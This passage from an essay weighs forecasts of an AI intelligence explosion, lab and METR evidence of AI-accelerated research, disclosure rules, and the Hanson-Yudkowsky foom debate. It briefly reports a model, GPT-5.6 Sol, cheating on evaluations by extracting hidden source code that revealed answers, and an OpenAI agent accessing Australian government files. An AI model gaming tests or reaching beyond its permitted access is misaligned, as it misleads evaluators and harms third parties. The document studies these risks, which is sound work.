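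In their basic model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and without any limits software would become infinitely good after about 100 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Forethought points out that even in this "fizzle," AI might improve about as fast as it does now, and it would already be good enough to do all the research. The report calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it.

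In a second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how much progress would follow. Their scenario begins with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years' progress in that time.

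The 60 percent depends on the initial speed-up as well as on feedback. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that automating research would immediately make software progress eight times as fast. At that constant speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall AI progress. The initial speed-up can therefore be enough for the three years without further acceleration, though acceleration would make the explosion bigger.

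That speed-up is therefore one of the most important numbers in the forecast, and part of the evidence for it is a survey of only five AI researchers. Their estimates of the speed-up for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times. The forecast also assumes that thinking can partly replace computing, with an elasticity of 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the true value is close to zero, the 900-fold increase in thinking would have a much smaller effect.

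How much further software can improve is even less certain. Forethought guesses that AI could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after research is automated. It assumes that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe, and that computing power does not grow, which makes the forecast too slow in that respect. Davidson and Houlden themselves have little confidence in the specific numbers.

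The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It argues that once AI has automated coding, further coding improvements will matter less because computing power will limit experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the model's median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

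A fast rise doesn't require that kind of acceleration, because computing power also grows in the model. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43 percent chance within three years. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional on nearly all intellectual tasks. Lifland raises the chances to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

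These forecasts are sensitive to modelling choices. The group's previous model put fully automated coding about three to five years earlier than the current one. The group moved the date mainly because it changed how it modelled AI's help with research, including by correcting a failure to account properly for diminishing returns. These changes affected the group's views more than new evidence about AI did.

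### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks the assumption of accelerating growth is implausible from the start. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the idea of a sustained explosion that leaves them as far ahead of us as we are ahead of mice. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that people should give such extraordinary claims very little credence until there are many excellent reasons to believe them.

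Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad accepts that AI may be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but he thinks the remaining problems are inherently harder, whether a person or a machine works on them.

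The growth models already include this difficulty and weigh it against the growing number of AI researchers. Drug research is different because a new drug does not produce more drug researchers.

Thorstad also cites the falling productivity of chip research as evidence, but it can support the other side. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated enormously. Chips could not do this, since extra transistors do not automatically become researchers and new chips need factories. But the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find and still allow an explosion.

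Thorstad is more convincing when he says that even mild diminishing returns add up over many rounds. In the example with an *r* of 0.7, the first 30-fold improvement takes about ten months, a thousandfold improvement takes more than four years, and a millionfold improvement takes ninety years. A laboratory could make rapid progress in its first year and still never come close to an intelligence explosion.

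He also expects bottlenecks, because a few steps that nobody can speed up limit the whole process. Tadepalli partly answers this objection with a model in which AI gradually takes over the remaining steps, though it does not cover physical ones such as building chips. The objection is also stronger against unlimited growth than against growth too fast for people to handle, because research could become many times faster before bottlenecks limited it.

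It seems reasonable to demand strong evidence that growth will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people, but very low credence in a short explosion is harder to justify. Estimates of the return to research are uncertain, but many are close to 1, and making a few years of progress in one year would require much less than Thorstad's target hypothesis does.

### What the laboratories report

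The companies that build AI have the best data on how much it helps them, but outsiders can seldom check what they report. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a longer program may be no better. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, which comes closer to measuring research taste. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

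In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision. To calculate these figures, the company divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated them. Tadepalli notes that the company published only totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so he could not use the data in his estimate.

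Having Claude do a quarter of the work need not speed up research very much. If it did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The pace of AI progress has not yet doubled for a sustained period. A doubling would mean a rise of about 30 ECI points a year, and the best score rose about 16 points in the year to September 2026. New methods take time to reach a released model, however, so the work Claude led in August may not have affected the scores yet.

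OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI's rapid progress in coding has not yet carried over to some of the work that matters most for the feedback.

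Researchers inside and outside the companies still take rapid automation seriously. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In May, Clark had estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

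A machine that can build its successor may not do it any faster than people would, so acceleration has to be forecast separately from automation. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction, gave 8 percent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could run a randomized trial to measure directly how much a more capable model improves researchers' productivity. The trial would give a much better figure than the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues had to infer from a survey.

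## Whether a rapid rise would be noticed

Gradualists deny that AI could advance too fast for anyone to notice. "Anyone" could mean four groups, which have very different access to the facts:

- The developer has test results for its own models long before it releases them.
- Outside experts mostly test what the developer releases or agrees to show them.
- Governments rely heavily on what developers and experts tell them.
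- The public would have to notice in time to act, and enough people would have to agree that action was needed.

The gradualist's claim that a rapid rise would be noticed is literally true even if only the developer notices. The claim matters, though, because people could slow down or prepare for a rise they knew about. That requires someone able and willing to intervene to find out while intervention still works. A developer may be unwilling because it profits from the rise, so the gradualist needs governments to notice in time, either on their own or through outside experts. The public doesn't strictly have to notice, but governments may need public pressure to act.

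### What is hard to hide

A training run that draws several gigawatts needs power lines, cooling equipment and building permits. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres partly from satellite images. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have to publish their spending every quarter. AI companies also need customers to help pay for their computing, so a big gain in ability would probably show up in some company's revenue. Once a company releases a model, thousands of people start testing it.

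A secret is also hard to keep among thousands of employees. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed a joint letter, and people like them would see an acceleration that lasted many months. The United States kept the atomic bomb secret from most of the world until Hiroshima, but it was a government at war and didn't need to impress customers or investors.

These signs all measure the size of the effort better than the ability of the machines. Employees can share opinions more freely than their employers' test results. A data centre looks the same from above whether the software inside has improved a little or a lot. If AI progress sped up because of better software, people who tracked chips and power use could miss it.

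### Models that outsiders never see

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* describes an investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

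METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, three of which finished training between July and October.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once internal models are included. The public ECI record fits his account, since the best score rose at about its usual pace in the year to September 2026.

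Developers have ordinary reasons to use a model before they release it. They need time to test it for safety, and a model that speeds up research is most valuable while competitors don't have it. If the improvement loop gets faster, the same delay leaves the public further behind. Suppose a company releases each model six months after finishing it. The public is one generation behind if the company finishes a new model every six months, and three behind if it finishes one every two months.

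The size of the acceleration is still uncertain. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On that measure, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

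Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests are misleading because they favour tasks a computer can mark. He points to data from OpenAI and Google about AI's performance on the companies' real work, which is much messier than the tests. Inside OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. So in November 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether a dramatic acceleration was under way.

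Even the developer, Anthropic, was unsure how large the speed-up from AI was. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

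In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had noticed that AI was speeding up its work, but had more trouble telling whether the speed-up had reached the level it had chosen as a warning.

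Outsiders cannot easily check who was right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster too. This worry is reasonable, so publishing everything is not an obvious solution. But withholding the evidence leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's willingness to give METR access.

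### Tests that run out

Outside experts need tests that the best models have not yet mastered. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, began to run short of sufficiently hard tasks in 2026. The task set METR introduced that January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. With so few long tasks, a handful of lucky successes or inaccurate task times can change the result a great deal. This is why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable.

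Errors in the human task times may also have made the best models look better than they were. METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions (2026) suggested that correcting these errors could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any figure from 0 to 60 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bigger problem because it often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's evaluation of the model (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it scored such attempts:

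| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That may well be right, but a real jump would be hard to recognize this way, because METR used the expected trend to help decide whether a model had departed from it.

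METR has since improved its tests, and in November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The old tasks could not have revealed this weakness, so better tests can correct exaggerated fears as well as false reassurance.

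The tests get harder to extend as models improve, because METR usually measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it. Thirty month-long tasks, each done by three people, would take one person seven and a half years of work. If horizons double every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to a month of working time, about 170 hours, in less than fourteen months. METR could hire many people at once, or estimate the times instead, but estimates would add error.

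METR also publishes horizons only for models that are already public, and it doesn't have the staff to test them all. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

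Forecasts cannot fully make up for weak tests, because experts have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with exceptional forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team that investigated Anthropic had also not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

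This is some evidence that a rapid rise would surprise the people whose job is to anticipate it. It is weaker evidence that they would miss one already in progress, since the Institute needed public results to discover the underestimate. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in real work, experts who underestimated benchmark results may have been less wrong about everything else.

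### From the company to the government

News of what an AI has done can take months to reach a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September.

The incident did not involve a rapid rise in ability, so it is evidence only about how information flows. In one respect it should have been an easy case, because the agent did something definite to somebody else's files. A gradual speed-up in research has no single moment to report. But a company probably watches its best new models more closely than it watches every agent.

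Whether a three-month delay is acceptable depends on the speed of progress. In that time, ability grows only 9 percent if it doubles every two years, but eightfold if it doubles every month. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a government three months behind has missed about six months of progress at the older rate, which seems manageable. In Forethought's scenario of three years' progress in one year, it would have missed nine months of progress, and in the version with ten years' progress in one year, two and a half years.

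### The missing fire alarm

The public could have all the evidence and still fail to act. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who had been told to ignore it.

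On Yudkowsky's reading, the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will have no such alarm. Every impressive result can be disputed, because the difficult tasks that machines master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and the creation of art as signs that AGI was close. Machines have since managed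 all four, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is close.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts would see a rapid rise coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw one. The people who know the most about a technology determine when it arrives, so anyone who knows less is likely to be even more surprised.

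These examples show that leading experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are. Yudkowsky picked technologies that arrived early, and a fair count would include those that experts called distant and that had still not arrived fifty years later. He acknowledges that many such forecasts were correct, but argues that the experts felt the same way when they were right as when they were wrong. One reader replied that the absence of visible progress is still weak evidence against a secret breakthrough, which seems correct.

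The essay is about when AGI will arrive and whether people will agree that it is near, rather than how fast AI will improve. It therefore gives little reason to think a rapid rise would go unnoticed, but good reason to think that people who saw it would argue about what they were seeing. Events in 2026 partly support this. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. By then, leading figures could clearly say such things without embarrassment. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with the call, and Yudkowsky had expected disagreement to last almost to the end.

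Another reader of the essay suggested that people obey fire alarms mainly because they have practised since childhood. If so, governments and companies could agree on a warning sign in advance and rehearse the response, even if the sign was somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's early warning threshold is an attempt at something similar, but deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research takes judgement, and the company and METR did not fully agree. A threshold would work better as an alarm if outsiders could check it using a number the company has to report.

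### What developers have to disclose

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have already passed disclosure rules for the developers of the most powerful models:

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. | The public does not get the internal-use summaries. Most incidents without death, injury or catastrophic harm do not count as critical. |
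| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident. | Developers do not have to report how much of their research AI does. |
| The EU's AI Act (these duties since August 2025) | Developers notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or when they know it will. They also assess its risks and report serious incidents. | The duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market, so a model used only inside a company can fall outside them. |

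California's rule on internal use comes closest to what the gradualist needs, because it can inform a government about models the public has never seen. But it covers catastrophic risk rather than the pace of progress, and a model can speed up research a great deal before anyone considers it a catastrophic risk. The EU's threshold is based on computing, which by METR's account was not what changed at Anthropic. Deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident don't shorten the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay in the Australian case.

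*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures that would reveal more. Some are fairly easy to collect, such as the number of researchers, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval. Others take more work, such as tracking how researchers spend their time or counting the times AI systems sabotaged experiments or hid misbehaviour.

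None of the measures is reliable alone. The share of spending that goes to computing rises when AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when a company buys more chips. If the number of researchers fell at the same time, and more of the computing went to running AI inside the company, automation would be a much more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would partly answer McCandlish's objection, although an industry total could hide an acceleration at a single company.

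Economists want some of the same numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research. They ask companies to publish this spending, the training compute of recent models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Outsiders could then estimate for themselves how strong the feedback is and whether it is approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

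Ord's proposal that developers report their generation times is simpler and would reveal little about a company's methods. If a developer reported that the time for each round had fallen from six months to two, a government would know that improvements were arriving three times as often, possibly before any new model was public. It would still need test scores to know how large the improvements were, and a strict definition of a round. Anthropic's three internal models, for example, finished training within a few months of each other, but their training may have overlapped, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether each model helped to build the next.

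## How small a powerful machine could be

Power lines, building permits and large chip orders reveal a powerful AI only if it needs a very large machine. If somebody could build one on a few computers at home, satellites would not find it, and a government might not know about it until it acted.

### A brain in a basement

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this possibility on a blog in 2008 and before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to the published research and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which soon outthinks the rest of the world. The AI could spread beyond the basement by renting more computers or breaking into poorly defended ones. He noted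 that human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

He was confident partly because the brain's design seems simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he thought at least 90 percent of that was junk. He therefore thought a good design mattered much more than a large stock of knowledge, and he guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to find one.

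Hanson thought that a mind is powerful mainly because of the huge number of facts, skills and routines it has accumulated. He compared it to a city. Somebody could build a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from the people already in it and the things they do. A mind in a basement would start with almost nothing and have to compete with a whole world that shares its discoveries.

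Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build better ones still. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had as good a chance as any small group of improving itself past everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

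They also disagreed about whether AI developers would trade improvements. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, as other industries have, and then to copy and sell one another's improvements, so that the whole economy would speed up. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs could hardly share anything they had learned. Even two AIs running the same program might form different internal concepts of an apple, and would need a special language to exchange them. Improvements would then stay inside the AI that made them, and one AI could get far ahead of the rest.

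Neither man doubted that a small machine could be powerful. They disagreed about how much work and knowledge it would take to make one. An audience member asked whether an object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt that a room-sized object could, and thought a phone-sized one probably could too. He also described a way for a small group to get far ahead. If researchers learned to simulate a scanned human brain only after computing had become very cheap, the first team to succeed could immediately run many copies. Nobody would have sold a weaker version first, because an almost correct simulation would be useless. He considered this timing unlikely.

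### How the predictions turned out

The online essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares what the two men predicted with what happened over the next fifteen years or so:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or simulated brains? | AI | Simulated brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
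| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing? | Algorithms | Computing, along with accumulated content | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |

The essay concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though someone who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a clear win for him. Nearly all leading systems now use the transformer, so an improvement to that design can help with text, images and speech. Developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and can even average the parameters of two related image generators and get a sensible mixture.

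Yudkowsky's view of computing fared worst. He guessed in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. Anyone who relied on that guess would have been very surprised by the years after 2012, when nearly every advance used far more computing power than the last. The guess could still be true, since nobody knows how small such a mind could be.

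The importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player without studying a single human game, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favour. Hanson replied that he had always expected that narrow programs could progress quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, learned from human players at first, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. The reasoning training that developers introduced in 2024 partly supports both men. It rewards correct answers instead of imitation, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by winning, but it starts with a model already trained on human text.

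These were mostly side predictions, and the main question remains open. Hanson better described the AI people have built so far, but that is weak evidence about a kind nobody has invented yet.

### What the human brain proves

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, enough to power some 47 million brains. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on something that weighs less than a laptop bag and uses less power than an old light bulb, so no law of physics rules out a compact, intelligent machine.

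The brain does not prove that anyone can build one soon. A tree proves that a machine can assemble itself from air, water and sunlight, and engineers are nowhere near making one. Nor does it show how far a small machine could surpass us, though Yudkowsky had a reason to expect a lot. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and his laptop's clock ticked two billion times. (A tick is much less than a thought, however. Today's chips are about as fast as his laptop, and a large language model still needs a great many ticks to produce one word.)

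The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the strongest recent case that a powerful AI could be built in a basement in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects researchers to discover a different kind of AI that learns as the brain does, and doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train this brain-like AI from scratch and then run it at human level and speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022, and tens of thousands of people around the world could afford to do so.

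His argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It repeats roughly the same unit about 100 million times, and he thinks it is essentially one general learning method. The same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. The instructions for it have to fit in the genome, so he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which gives quick results but helps much less once they have absorbed what people already know. An AI that had to work everything out itself would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it reached the human level, it could probably surpass it with little extra work, as game-playing programs have done.

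Byrnes therefore expects the step from the first impressive version to superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most two years of calendar time. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. The transition he describes would not need recursive self-improvement, although that could make it faster.

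Christiano's argument about easy gains applies here too, because companies should have found such a method already. Byrnes admits that such late breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, though he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases. He points out that a simple idea can still be hard to find. Mathematicians have often taken many years to find a proof that looks elegant afterwards.

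Researchers could also understand the core of an idea and still need years of experiments to make it work well. Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already published around 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which researchers could quickly use once they understood the outline. He also argues that anyone who expects slow progress has to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one.

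That is a fair challenge, but his inability to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists. His figures for hardware and research are guesses, and he does not defend his premise that language models will fall short. The brain supports his claim that a compact design exists, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many person-years separate an impressive version from an overwhelming one. His forecast of a sudden local takeoff depends on that number.

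### Large to train, small to run

A data centre trains new models and serves huge numbers of users at once, so comparing it with one brain is misleading. It is fairer to compare training a model with a person's upbringing, and running a model with a person's thinking.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that training a leading model takes tens of gigawatt-hours of energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, so a 50-gigawatt-hour training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in that time. By this measure, present training methods are far less efficient than the brain, which is one reason to think much smaller machines are possible.

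Running a trained model takes far less. The same paper cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, depending on the model's size, and uses 0.0005 as a middle value. That is 1.8 joules, so a model that writes ten tokens a second uses about 18 watts, about as much as a brain. At the lowest measurement it would use about 4 watts, and at the highest, 72. These figures don't show whether ten tokens a second are worth as much as a person's thoughts.

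Memory also limits how small the machine can be. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model fits on four of them. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the smallest installation that can run the model would fit in a cupboard and use about 8 kilowatts, as much as 400 human brains.

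The 18-watt and 8-kilowatt figures are both right, because chips work most efficiently when they handle many conversations at once. They fetch a parameter from memory and use it for all the conversations before fetching the next one. A single user would leave most of the chips' capacity idle.

These figures give a rough idea of how many copies a site the size of Colossus 2 could run if it did nothing else:

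- At 18 watts each, 946 megawatts would power about 53 million copies. The range of measurements gives anything from 13 to 260 million.
- At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site would have about 470,000 chips, enough to hold some 118,000 complete sets of parameters.
- To reach 53 million copies, each set would have to serve about 450 conversations at the same time.

Each conversation also needs its own memory, and long tasks need a lot of it, so the practical number could be several times lower, though it would still be in the millions. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 was 600,000 copies on the 27 megawatts that trained it, or 45 watts per copy, which is within the same range.

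### Whether many copies are one machine

The quasi-god is supposed to be a single machine, so ten million copies of a model may not qualify. Yudkowsky himself argued that more minds are a poor substitute for a better one. Four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not like one scientist who has read and connected all their papers, because speech carries too little information to join separate minds into one.

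Copies of a model have one advantage over his scientists because they start with identical parameters and so share everything the model learned in training, down to the same concept of an apple. But what a copy learns while working stays in its own conversation until the copy shares it, usually in writing, or the developer retrains the model. Millions of copies that exchange messages are closer to a very large company with unusually similar employees than to one enormous mind. Byrnes expects that brain-like AIs could do better by directly merging what different copies have learned into one network.

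Whether the copies could dominate depends less on how tightly they are connected than on whether they work towards the same end. Ten million copies following one plan would be a single opponent to everyone else, even if they ran in a hundred buildings. If they worked instead for a million customers with conflicting instructions, they would be no more a single power than all English speakers are. The hardware is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the number and size of the machines whether step 5, in which one machine gets all the gains, has happened.

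### The falling price of a fixed ability

The first machine with a new ability may be large, but later ones with the same ability are usually much cheaper. Researchers disagree about how quickly the price falls because they hold ability constant in different ways.

The simplest method compares prices per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a million tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and 10 cents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell by a factor of 600, or almost fourfold a year. This understates the improvement, because Gemini 2.0 Flash was also much better than GPT-3. It beat the original GPT-4 on most tests, at one three-hundredth of GPT-4's price about two years earlier.

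A second method is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of ability. *Photons = Tokens* cites Appenzeller's estimate that this price falls about tenfold a year. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the rate varied from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the required score.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) looks at how list prices vary with ability across the AI models on sale. Official price indices often track each product for as long as shops sell it, which works badly for AI. If a company sells three models in turn at the same price, each twice as capable as the last, such an index records no change, although a unit of ability now costs a quarter as much. The paper found that prices adjusted for ability fell only about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, though this was about seven times as fast as this kind of index suggested.

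| Measure | How much cheaper per year | Time to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed level (Appenzeller) | 10× | 3 years |
| Price per token, GPT-3 to Gemini 2.0 Flash (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 4× | 5 years |
| List prices adjusted for ability (*The Price of Intelligence*) | 1.6× | 14 years |

The first row is the most relevant to someone who wants one ability as cheaply as possible. The last row relates ability to list prices, not what buyers pay, and covers a more recent and much shorter period. None of the rows measures physical size directly, since companies can also lower prices by accepting less profit.

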